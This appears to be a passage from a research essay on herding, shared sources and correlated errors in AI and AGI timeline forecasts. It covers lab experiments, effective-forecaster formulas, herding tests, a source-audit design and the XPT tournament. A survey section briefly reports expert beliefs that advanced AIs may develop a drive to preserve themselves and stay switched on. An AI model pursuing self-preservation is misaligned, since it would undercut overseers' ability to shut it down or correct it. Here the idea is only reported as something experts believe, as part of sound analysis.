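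Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake even when told exactly where the information comes from. They asked participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the first computer's 12, then the average of that 12 with each of the other estimates, giving 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone in the second group could undo the averaging, so both groups had the same information and the same best answer, 7.75.

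In this example, the median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Simply averaging the four messages gives 9.88. The second group's answers differed significantly from the first group's in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction expected if people counted the first computer several times. Most people in the second group either got it right or ignored the repetition almost completely. Tripling the reward didn't change the bias, so it doesn't seem to have come from laziness.

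On the other hand, the mistake nearly disappeared when there were only two computers and one averaged message. Most people also avoided it when they had to work with both formats, which drew their attention to the difference. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the arithmetic and mainly have trouble noticing the repetition and thinking it through. This is fairly encouraging, because telling an official that two briefings both rely on METR's time horizons is much easier than making the official better at statistics. But the experimenters gave the students a diagram of where their information came from, and nobody gives officials one for their briefings.

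Repeated counting gives too much weight to the most repeated source, whether its dates are early or late. Enke and Zimmermann point out that if the shared source is right on average, the resulting beliefs are too, but they swing too far each time. In 2021, people who counted Cotra's report several times would have ended up too close to 2050. In 2026, the same habit could pull people too close to the lab leaders' dates.

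There is also evidence that people can avoid the mistake in ordinary conversation. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015), in *Treasure Hunt*, ran an online game in 2006 with 789 students at a US university. Each student received a suggested answer to each of three two-option questions, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon found a treasure. The organisers told them that the suggestions could be wrong but that most players had received the right one. The students had four days to talk to one another and change their guesses, and anyone who got all three right would receive cinema tickets.

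Only 55% of the suggestions were correct, but 61.3% of the students' final guesses were. The students did not seem to count the same suggestion twice when it reached them by different routes, probably because they told each other who had received it. If anything, they could have given other students' suggestions more weight. A suggestion given to someone a student had talked to directly affected that student's guess only about 40% as much as the student's own suggestion, and information never travelled more than about two steps.

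Mobius and colleagues suspect that repeated counting is worse for subjects people discuss a lot, because information then travels further, loses its source and arrives in larger amounts. People discuss AI timelines a lot, at least in San Francisco. A student in the treasure hunt could say "Anna's suggestion was Napoleon", but someone who says their median is 2032 often can't say whose evidence that estimate rests on. The organisers of the 2022 deference survey wanted people to name whom they deferred to, which would restore the information about sources that seems to have protected the students from repeated counting.

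### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, consider managers who want to look competent as well as make the right decision. In their model, good managers have useful information and bad ones have only noise, but neither the managers nor their employers know which are which. Good managers tend to receive similar information because it reflects something real. If the second manager makes the same investment as the first, employers therefore think it more likely that both are good. If he makes a different one, they suspect that at least one of them is bad, and it could be him. So he may copy the first manager even when his own information favors a different choice.

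Banerjee notes that reputational herding can happen with only two people, whereas his own model needs more people before herding does any damage. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that Scharfstein and Stein's model needs fewer assumptions than Scharfstein and Stein had thought. Managers will generally copy one another even if the good managers' information isn't especially similar. If Ottaviani and Sørensen are right, reputational herding could be more widespread, because it doesn't require experts to share a source.

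In a hypothetical example, an adviser thinks there's a 60% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2040, but all her colleagues say it will. If she agrees with them, she gains one point of reputation if they are right and loses one if they are wrong. If she dissents, she gains two points if she is right and loses five if she is wrong. On average, she can expect to lose 0.2 points by agreeing and 0.8 by dissenting. With these payoffs, dissent is better for her reputation only if she is more than two-thirds sure that her colleagues are wrong. If she agrees, anyone who hears her forecast will think she shares her colleagues' view, and they may well be making the same calculation.

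Other rewards push forecasters apart. In 2006, Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled a contest in which the most accurate forecaster takes the prize. Suppose nine forecasters have said 2032, and a tenth thinks that 2032 has a 40% chance of winning and 2040 has a 15% chance. Her expected share of the prize is 15% if she says 2040, but only 4% if she says 2032, because she would split the prize ten ways. She will therefore exaggerate how much she disagrees, and her forecast will make opinion look more diverse than it is.

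Both incentives probably affect the heads of AI companies. A chief executive who says AGI is three years away will find it easier to raise money and hire researchers than one who says 20, and nobody will single him out if the whole industry turns out to be wrong. But he also gains from being ahead of his rivals, which may be partly why Sam Altman gives an earlier date than anyone else. Yann LeCun has a reason to emphasise his disagreement, since his new company makes more sense to investors if large language models are a dead end. None of this shows that any of them is insincere. Nor is it necessarily herding, because executives who all benefit from saying "soon" could give similar dates without listening to one another.

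Grantmakers rarely publish their forecasts, so their reputations depend more on what they fund. An unusual grant can draw criticism for a long time. People were still arguing about Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI years later. A programme officer who backs the same kind of project as other funders is less exposed to such criticism. However, many donors in this field pride themselves on finding neglected problems, and they may gain a lot from an unfashionable grant that succeeds. It's hard to say which incentive is stronger without records of grants that funders considered and turned down.

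Officials seem to have the clearest reason to herd. If they prepare for AGI in 2030 and it doesn't arrive, they can say that the leading companies and experts expected it. If they ignore the warnings and it does arrive, they will have made a mistake that others avoided. Ursula von der Leyen's argument that the EU should heed the developers' own warnings is reasonable, and it would also be a good defence if the warnings turned out to be wrong. The safe position depends on what an official's peers are doing, though. Most members of the US Congress have said little or nothing about AGI, so it is safer for them to stay silent too.

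### What happens to the accuracy of the crowd?

Jan Lorenz and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on herding in 2011, with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated quantities such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy and the number of murders in the country in a year, and earned money for getting close. They answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the average answer of the other people in their group of 12, or all the individual answers.

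When students could see what others had said, their answers moved closer together, but the group's average became no more accurate. As the answers converged, the truth ended up nearer the edge of their range or outside it, so the range would have given an outsider a worse idea of what was plausible. The students also became more confident, although the group hadn't learned anything. All three effects might also occur when a minister asks a panel for an AI timeline after its members have been talking to each other for a year.

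If people's answers bunch together around the same average, those who started furthest out usually end up closer to the truth. An official who abandons an eccentric date for a panel's average will often have improved their own forecast, but their estimate becomes less useful to anyone who wants to combine it with the others.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more hopeful result in 2017, in a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. People in groups of 40 estimated things like the number of calories in a photographed meal, then revised their answers twice. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of the same number of neighbours, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. In others, one person was connected to everybody. In a third set, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

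In the groups without a central person, people's answers became more alike and the group's average became more accurate. Becker and colleagues explain this by saying that people whose first answers were good tended to stick to them, while those whose answers were bad moved further towards their neighbours.

Suppose three forecasters predict 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the correct answer is 2040. Their average is 2050. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the average and the last moves halfway, their forecasts become 2041, 2050 and 2055, and the new average is a little under 2049. The average improves because the forecaster who was right moved by only one year, while the one who was furthest out moved by five. But if the forecaster who said 2060 is instead at the centre of the network, and the other two each move halfway towards his date, the average becomes 2055.

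In the experiment, the groups with a central person became less reliable. Whether they improved depended largely on whether that person's answer happened to pull the average towards the truth or away from it. The example of the eleven people has the same imbalance, because the woman in the middle counted for 35% of the answer.

AI forecasting looks more like the centralised groups in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Ajeya Cotra stood out in the 2022 deference survey, and METR's time horizons now feed into many people's dates. But the experiment assigned the central position at random, while people listened to Cotra because she had thought about the question more than almost anyone. A group with an unusually well-informed person at its centre may do better than a group of equals. It is less clear that the most accurate forecasts still get the most attention once they reach politicians, who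 may remember a vivid scenario better than a careful model.

Both experiments have a more basic problem when applied to AI. People often have a rough sense of how much they know about calories, and the average improved in the groups of equals because those who knew more held their ground. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so the most stubborn forecasters might be the most confident rather than the best informed. If stubbornness is unrelated to accuracy, talking will bring forecasts closer together without making their average more accurate, as happened in Zurich.

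### Which of these fit AI forecasts?

Cascades are the worst fit because they depend on people making a coarse choice, such as yes or no, which hides most of what they know. Bikhchandani and colleagues deliberately chose this as the least informative case, and note that a wrong consensus can correct itself if people see one another's evidence. People reveal much of that evidence when they state a full probability. The table uses five advisers from the earlier example, the first two with "yes" readings and the other three with "no" readings.

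| Adviser | Private reading | Answer if only yes or no is possible | Stated probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Second | Yes | Yes | 84% |
| Third | No | Yes | 70% |
| Fourth | No | Yes | 50% |
| Fifth | No | Yes | 30% |

In the middle column, the minister hears five people say yes, even though most of the evidence points to no. When the advisers state probabilities, each one's reading shows up as a rise or fall from the previous number, and by the fifth adviser the group has changed its mind. In their later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) associate cascades with learning being completely blocked, and distinguish this from the inaccurate decisions that can follow from watching others. A forecaster who states a probability and revises it as evidence comes in is unlikely to block learning completely,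 though her number can still be wrong.

Cascades can return when people don't report everything they know. Someone might round 38% to "about 40%" because a respected colleague said 40%, or wait for others to update before publishing anything. Financial markets are a useful comparison because prices, like probability estimates, move continuously and convey information. Romano notes in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that some theorists have found ways for cascades to form in markets, even though you might expect such prices to prevent herding.

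Most decisions about AI are also coarser than the forecasts behind them. A legislator votes for or against a bill, a funder makes a grant or doesn't, and a researcher signs an open letter or doesn't. Later signatories of the letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw her forecast could see who had already signed but not how sure those people had been, and the same is true of letters warning about AI. Signing could therefore cascade even if every signatory's forecast was independent.

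Repeated counting fits much better. It happens when people pass on numbers without saying where they came from, as they do whenever they quote a median in a meeting or a headline. Stating a full probability distribution doesn't prevent it, because a reader can count the same distribution twice as easily as the same date. Frequent revision might make it worse. If METR changes one estimate and ten forecasters move their dates within a month, anyone following them will see ten updates in the same direction and may react to each one.

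Reputation matters for public forecasts too, since they have names attached, but how much it matters probably depends on how soon the forecasts can be checked. When the answer won't be known for 25 years, the audience can only judge a forecaster by whether she sounds sensible now, which usually means not straying too far from what other respected people think. A forecast for next year carries less of this pressure because the audience will soon judge the forecaster mainly by whether she was right.

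Some evidence from economic forecasting suggests that people can see each other's forecasts without herding. In *Models of Inattention and Expectation Updates*, Giacomini, Skreta and Turén studied a survey in which forecasters could revise their forecasts at any time and see everyone else's. They found no sign of herding. The forecasters trusted their own models heavily and kept disagreeing, until a crisis made them lose that trust and change their approach. But economic forecasters regularly find out how accurate they were, and people who forecast the arrival of AGI have had very little such feedback so far.

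## How are dependence and diversity of belief measured?

Suppose a minister has AGI forecasts from twenty people and wants to know how many separate opinions they amount to. Most statistics for estimating this require a record of how wrong the same people were on many earlier questions. Nobody has such a record for AGI, so researchers have to use questions that get answered sooner, such as how well AI will do on a test next year, and hope the results also apply to AGI forecasts. Disagreement is easier to measure because it requires only the forecasts.

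### Uncertainty and disagreement

When each forecaster gives a full probability distribution, you can average the distributions into one that represents the whole group. Its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, splits exactly in two:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

The average variance of the forecasters' probability distributions measures how unsure each forecaster is on average, and the variance of the distributions' means measures how much the forecasters disagree.

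Suppose one adviser's distribution for the year AGI arrives has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of four years, and another's has a mean of 2044 and a standard deviation of eight. Their variances are 16 and 64, which average 40. Each mean is six years from the midpoint of 2038, so the variance of the means is 36. The total variance is 76, of which 53% comes from the advisers' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them.

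Murphy and colleagues did this calculation for LEAP's experts. Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within each forecaster and 51% from disagreement between them. Disagreement made up 47% of the variation in forecasts of how many US ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles will provide in 2030, and 59% in forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales that year. Members of the public disagreed more relative to their own uncertainty, which made up only 37% of the variation in their forecasts.

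These percentages are approximate. The experts gave three points on their distributions (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles), and Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to them. Many curves fit the same three points but differ in their tails, and the tails have a large effect on the variance. Dates for AGI raise another problem, because someone who sees a 20% chance that it never arrives has no mean date. It's easier to ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed year.

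Measuring uncertainty also requires each forecaster's probability distribution, because a panel can agree closely while each of its members is very unsure. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) found almost no relationship between disagreement and uncertainty in professional forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area.

Forecasters who disagree widely may still rely on the same evidence. Suppose the two advisers relied on the same misleading test results, which made both their dates six years too early. Without that mistake they would have said 2038 and 2050. The variance of their means would still be 36, and their own variances would still average 40. An error that shifts every forecast by the same amount doesn't change the spread, however large the error is. LEAP's 51% rules out the possibility that its experts all copied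 the same numbers, but it doesn't measure how much evidence they share.

It's also unclear why they disagree, but profession doesn't seem to be the reason. Only 32 of Murphy and colleagues' 408 comparisons between professions were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. A minister who recruits one adviser from each profession may get less variety of opinion than she expects.

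### How many forecasters is a panel worth?

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calculates how many independent forecasters would provide as much information as a given group of dependent ones. The answer depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between two forecasters' errors. ρ is 0 if knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help you predict the other's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together.

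If one forecaster's squared error is σ² on average, the mean of k independent forecasts has an expected squared error of σ²/k. For n forecasts whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, it is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, 100 forecasters are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent ones. Adding more forecasters never raises this effective number above 1/ρ.

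| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from 10 to 100 people adds the equivalent of about half an independent forecaster. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, also found the result surprising and used geometry to explain why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

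Experts' judgments in other fields are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, lists correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many advertising pages it would sell in a year, and the average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. If their errors also had an average correlation of 0.60, the thirteen together provided about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters.

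However, estimates can be correlated even when their errors aren't. Two excellent forecasters would both predict more pages in good years and fewer in bad ones, so their estimates would rise and fall together even if their small errors were unrelated. Putting the correlation between their estimates into the formula would undervalue the forecasters. To measure the correlation between errors, you need the same people's answers to many questions that have since been settled.

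Broomell and Budescu also show how people's estimates can become highly correlated even if they never speak to one another. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available indicators and adds some random error. Suppose two advisers both judge the pace of AI from test results and spending on computing, with both indicators on the same scale. One gives test results two-thirds of the weight and the other gives them one-third. Even if the two indicators are unrelated and the advisers add no errors of their own, their estimates will have a correlation of 0.8. If the indicators themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the estimates rises to 0.93, which an outsider could easily mistake for evidence of copying.

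In the same model, experts who make more random errors are less correlated. A low correlation can therefore mean that the experts are careless. The effective number can't be used to detect this, because it counts forecasters who are only as accurate as the panel's members. The effective number also leaves out any constant bias. If everyone's forecasts are always five years too early, the usual correlation formula subtracts those five years before comparing their errors.

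The formula also applies only to a simple average. Suppose nine of ten equally accurate advisers have copied one report and the tenth has worked alone. The average correlation between pairs is 0.8, so the formula gives an effective number of 1.2. But if the minister finds out who copied, she can give the report and the tenth adviser half the weight each, which gives her the equivalent of two independent estimates. Learning where the forecasts came from helps her more than hiring another ninety people who had read the report.

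Adding a less accurate forecaster can improve a group's average more than adding a more accurate one whose errors are closely correlated with the group's. Suppose three forecasters each tend to miss by ten years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Their average tends to miss by about 8.6 years. Adding a fourth forecaster with the same accuracy and correlation would reduce that to 8.4. Adding one who tends to miss by 15 years, but whose errors are unrelated to the others', would reduce it to 7.4. Broomell and Budescu credit Robin Hogarth with the general result, published in 1978, that adding experts helps more if they lower the group's average correlation than if they are just the most accurate people available.

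### Does more diversity make the average more accurate?

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised an equation that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individual forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast AGI for 2030, 2034 and 2044, and it arrives in 2040. They miss by ten, six and four years, so their squared errors are 100, 36 and 16, which average 50.67. Their average forecast is 2036. The three dates are six, two and eight years from that average, so their variance is (36 + 4 + 64)/3, or 34.67. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 16, which is the squared error of the average forecast, since 2036 misses by four years.

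*Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) applies the equation to seven analysts who predicted the first dozen picks in the 2005 draft of American football players. Their squared errors averaged 137.3 and their predictions had a variance of 102.9, so the squared error of the group's average was 34.4. The best analyst's was 75. Page points out that a group's average won't always beat its best member. In the AGI example, the average only matches the person who said 2044, since both miss by four years.

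The equation is true of any set of numbers. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* notes that under many other measures of error, you can also expect to do better with the average than with a forecast picked at random. The variance depends only on the forecasts, so you can calculate it before AGI arrives. Whenever AGI does arrive, the squared error of 2036 will be 34.67 lower than the average squared error of the three individual dates, but you can't know how accurate 2036 is until then.

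Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability. But adding diversity won't necessarily improve a group's forecast, because changing an individual forecast usually changes the individual errors as well as the variance.

| Forecasts | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2034, 2044 | 2036 | 50.67 | 34.67 | 16 |
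| 2018, 2034, 2044 | 2032 | 178.67 | 114.67 | 64 |
| 2030, 2034, 2056 | 2040 | 130.67 | 130.67 | 0 |

Replacing 2030 with 2018 more than triples the variance and increases the average's error from four years to eight. Replacing 2044 with 2056 increases the variance slightly more than that but makes the average exactly right, even though 2056 is 16 years too late. Whether the new forecast helps or hurts depends on which side of the truth it is on, which nobody knows in advance.

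*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the political theorist Hélène Landemore for this mistake. Landemore wrote that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. According to the paper, you can't change one term and assume that the others stay fixed, and without some control on ability, diversity eventually increases the largest error a group could make.

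Page's slides give the best-known example of a successful crowd estimate, in which people guessed the weight of a steer. The guesses had an average squared error of 2,956.0 and a variance of 2,955.4, so the squared error of the crowd's average guess was 0.6. The guesses varied a lot, but the errors above and below the true weight nearly cancelled out. If everyone had guessed 100 pounds heavier, the variance would have been the same, but the crowd's average would have been about 100 pounds off.

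The equation is also a poor argument for modesty, the view that people should move towards the majority's opinion, as a LessWrong post, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, argues. If all three forecasters adopted 2036, their average individual error would fall from 50.67 to 16 and their variance to zero, but the minister who averages their dates would still be four years out.

The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018) describes surveys and simulations that Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett used to compare diverse groups with more similar ones. Diversity typically made little difference to the accuracy of predictions and estimates. Diversity helps when people make different errors, and their backgrounds may be a poor guide to whether they do.

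### Inferring shared information from results

In 1998 Orie Barron, Oliver Kim, Steve Lim and Douglas Stevens proposed a way to infer how much information financial analysts have in common, using their forecasts of company earnings and the earnings later reported. They compared the error of the average forecast with the spread of the individual forecasts. Independent errors should mostly cancel out when you average enough forecasts, so any error that remains probably comes from something the analysts share.

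Suppose ten forecasters answer many questions. Call the average spread of their forecasts D (the variance, dividing by n − 1) and the average squared error of their mean forecast E. If their errors were independent, E would be about D/n. Whatever is left over is the shared part of the error, and the correlation is the shared part divided by the whole:

ρ = (E − D/n) / (E − D/n + D)

Suppose ten forecasters' estimates have a sample variance (D) of 70, and their average has an expected squared error (E) of 37. Independent errors would account for 70/10, or 7, of that 37, so the other 30 comes from error the forecasters share. Each forecaster's expected squared error is then 70 + 30, or 100. The correlation between their errors is 30/100, or 0.3, and their average is about as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent forecasters (100/37).

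A single question can't provide this estimate, even after it is settled. The forecasts of 2030, 2034 and 2044 have a spread of 52. If AGI arrives in 2040, the formula gives a correlation of about −0.03, which would suggest that the forecasters were independent. If it arrives in 2050, the same forecasts give 0.77. Researchers would need dozens of settled questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same piece of news.

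The method also assumes that analysts report their honest beliefs and use their information well. If they herd, the spread shrinks, and the formula counts their copying as shared information. An unforeseeable event has a similar effect, because it makes everyone wrong in the same direction. If a war cut off the supply of advanced chips, even forecasters who shared no sources would all have predicted dates that were too early.

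In 2006, Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a test for herding itself. They compared each analyst's forecast with the consensus at the time and with the eventual result. An analyst who herds reports a number too close to the consensus, so the result tends to be higher than her forecast when she is above the consensus and lower when she is below it. If an analyst exaggerates her disagreement, the result tends to fall on the consensus side of her forecast.

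The test statistic, S, is the average of two proportions:

S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too low)

An analyst who reports her honest median should overshoot half the time, so S should be about 0.5. A lower value suggests herding toward the consensus, while a higher one suggests that analysts exaggerate their differences from it. If 60 out of 100 above-consensus forecasts prove too high and 62 out of 100 below-consensus forecasts prove too low, S is the average of the two rates, 0.61.

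Averaging the two proportions makes the test less sensitive to surprises that affect everyone. For example, unexpected good news might raise all the results, so that only 45 of the above-consensus forecasts prove too high while 77 of the below-consensus forecasts prove too low. S would still be 0.61. In practice the two changes won't cancel exactly, but the test is much less likely than the 1998 measure to register bad luck as dependence.

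Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts tended to "anti-herd", publishing forecasts further from the consensus than their own information justified. Some may do this because they gain by standing out, though overconfidence in their own information would produce the same pattern. Either way, the spread of their forecasts exaggerates how much they disagree. If AI forecasters do the same, a survey of their published timelines would overstate the diversity of their beliefs.

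The test can give a value of 0.5 even when forecasters aren't independent. If everyone reads the same report, gives it the weight it deserves and states their forecast honestly, they will pass the test even if the report is wrong and they all share its error. The two methods therefore work best together. To apply them to AI, researchers would need dated forecasts, a record of the consensus each forecaster could see, and enough questions that have been resolved. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores could meet these conditions, but forecasts of AGI can't yet.

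### Beliefs that come in bundles

Two people's forecasts can also be linked because they share a wider outlook on AI. Researchers can look for such outlooks by asking many people about several beliefs and calculating which answers are correlated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant.

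The beliefs formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people tend to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also tend to want AGI sooner. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people tend to think that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

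If beliefs cluster like this, a panel can contain fewer distinct opinions than it seems to. An adviser who says that we can always turn AI off, that it won't have its own goals and that its risks are overstated may be expressing a single opinion in three ways. Two advisers from the same cluster may also make the same mistake about risk without having copied each other's estimates.

Correlations can appear just because a survey mixes different groups. Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. For the statement that we can always turn AIs off, the averages were 1.29 among safety researchers, 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, so even if the two answers were unrelated within each group, the gap between safety researchers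 and everyone else would produce a covariance of about 0.24. Dividing that by the product of the answers' standard deviations, 1.19 × 1.32, gives a correlation of 0.15 across the whole sample.

This correlation is below Field's threshold of 0.25, so the clusters probably reflect more than a contrast between safety researchers and everyone else. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, no stronger than the one between safety leaders' timelines and their risk estimates. Field's method sorts statements rather than people into clusters, so many respondents could hold a mixture of both outlooks. On seven of the nine statements, the average answer was within half a point of neutral.

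The sample is also a problem. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single Cambridge fellowship, so some views that seem typical of safety researchers may be particular to a group of people who know one another.

Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. Learning about them may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them, and one survey can't show how much each contributes. Respondents also gave their views before and after reading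 a short text, which is a better way to test whether arguments change minds.

### What an audit of sources would record

All these methods are attempts to infer the sources of people's answers from the answers themselves. Asking people would be more direct. A source audit of an advisory panel could record each member's independent impression before seeing anyone else's estimate, their final estimate, and who or what moved them from one to the other.

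To make the answers comparable, the auditor would give everyone the same definition of AGI. Before the panel meets or receives a briefing, each adviser would privately write down the years by which they think AGI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, along with the sources they relied on most. After the discussion, they would do this again and name what changed their minds. The auditor would then trace each source back as far as possible. The table shows possible records for three imaginary advisers.

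| | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impression (median) | 2042 | 2052 | 2046 |
| Final estimate (median) | 2035 | 2038 | 2047 |
| What moved it | A colleague who said 2032 | A forecasting report that said 2032 | An economist who said 2050 |
| Where that came from | METR's time horizons | METR's time horizons | A survey of businesses |
| Share of the distance moved | 70% | 70% | 25% |

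The last row is a simple measure of influence:

share moved = (final estimate − independent impression) / (source's estimate − independent impression)

Adviser A started at 2042 and moved seven years towards a forecast of 2032, ending at 2035. Adviser B started at 2052 and moved 14 years towards the same forecast, ending at 2038. Both therefore gave that forecast 70% of the weight in their final date. A minister would probably still take them for separate opinions, because their dates are three years apart and they name different sources.

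The auditor can use these shares to estimate an effective number without waiting for AGI. If the source's errors and each adviser's own errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the errors of A and B is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.84, and the two count as about 1.1 independent advisers. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about the errors, and it would understate their dependence if their independent impressions also shared a source.

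The shares can mislead in other ways. If an adviser already thought 2032 and then read a report that said 2032, her date hasn't changed, but she may have become much more confident, which would show up as a smaller gap between her 10% and 90% years. When several sources move an adviser's date in different directions, the auditor could ask hypothetical questions instead, such as "What would your date be if METR found that its time horizons were twice as long as they should be?" If nine out of ten advisers would move their dates by several years, the panel depends heavily on METR, regardless of what its members remember reading.

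Some material for an audit already exists in the first three LEAP surveys, where experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. One cited METR's results as implying that AI would be capable of weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Researchers could search these explanations for the sources cited most often and check whether experts who cite the same source make similar forecasts. But the experts weren't asked to list their sources, so the search would miss influences they forgot or didn't think worth mentioning.

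An independent impression, the estimate someone would give without having seen anyone else's, is the hardest thing to record accurately. Someone who has followed AI for years has already seen dozens of other people's dates. An audit can establish that an adviser formed an impression before the panel's discussion, but not that the adviser's earlier reading had no influence on it. Officials who are new to the subject could give their first estimates before their first briefing, but they would know the least about it.

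## Have AI forecasts moved and erred together?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but many predictions of how well AI would do on particular tests can now be checked. Experts and superforecasters mostly erred in the same direction, by expecting too little progress. Many forecasters have also moved their AGI dates in the same direction at about the same time. Herding could produce both patterns, but forecasters who had never influenced one another would also err together if they relied on the same misleading evidence, and move together if they saw the same news.

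In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on two hard tests, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects). As a group they badly underestimated the results, and forecasters did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). That paper says experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins, and that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. It also reports that some forecasts were much closer, with Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus the best calibrated.

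### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They all estimated the chance of human extinction from various causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered shorter-term questions, including several about AI progress.

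Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their reasoning, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose teammates found their comments most useful.

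The XPT therefore recorded participants' views before the discussion, then gave them four months in which they could adopt one another's views. The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| | First forecast, made alone | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, down from 12 times at the start. The superforecasters' estimate also fell, so only the experts moved towards the other group. Karger suggests that news at the time may have reassured them. The convergence is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but he puts little weight on that. Teammates who have spent months reading the same arguments don't provide independent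 evidence when they all change their minds.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were, which may have made their own forecasts seem more typical to them than they were.

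Some of the arguments were about whether to defer to other people's views. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that Ord's view was an opinion, not evidence. These exchanges did not resolve the disagreement. By contrast, experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts. Geology and astronomy provide a long record of such events, so people could reach the same number without having to persuade each other.

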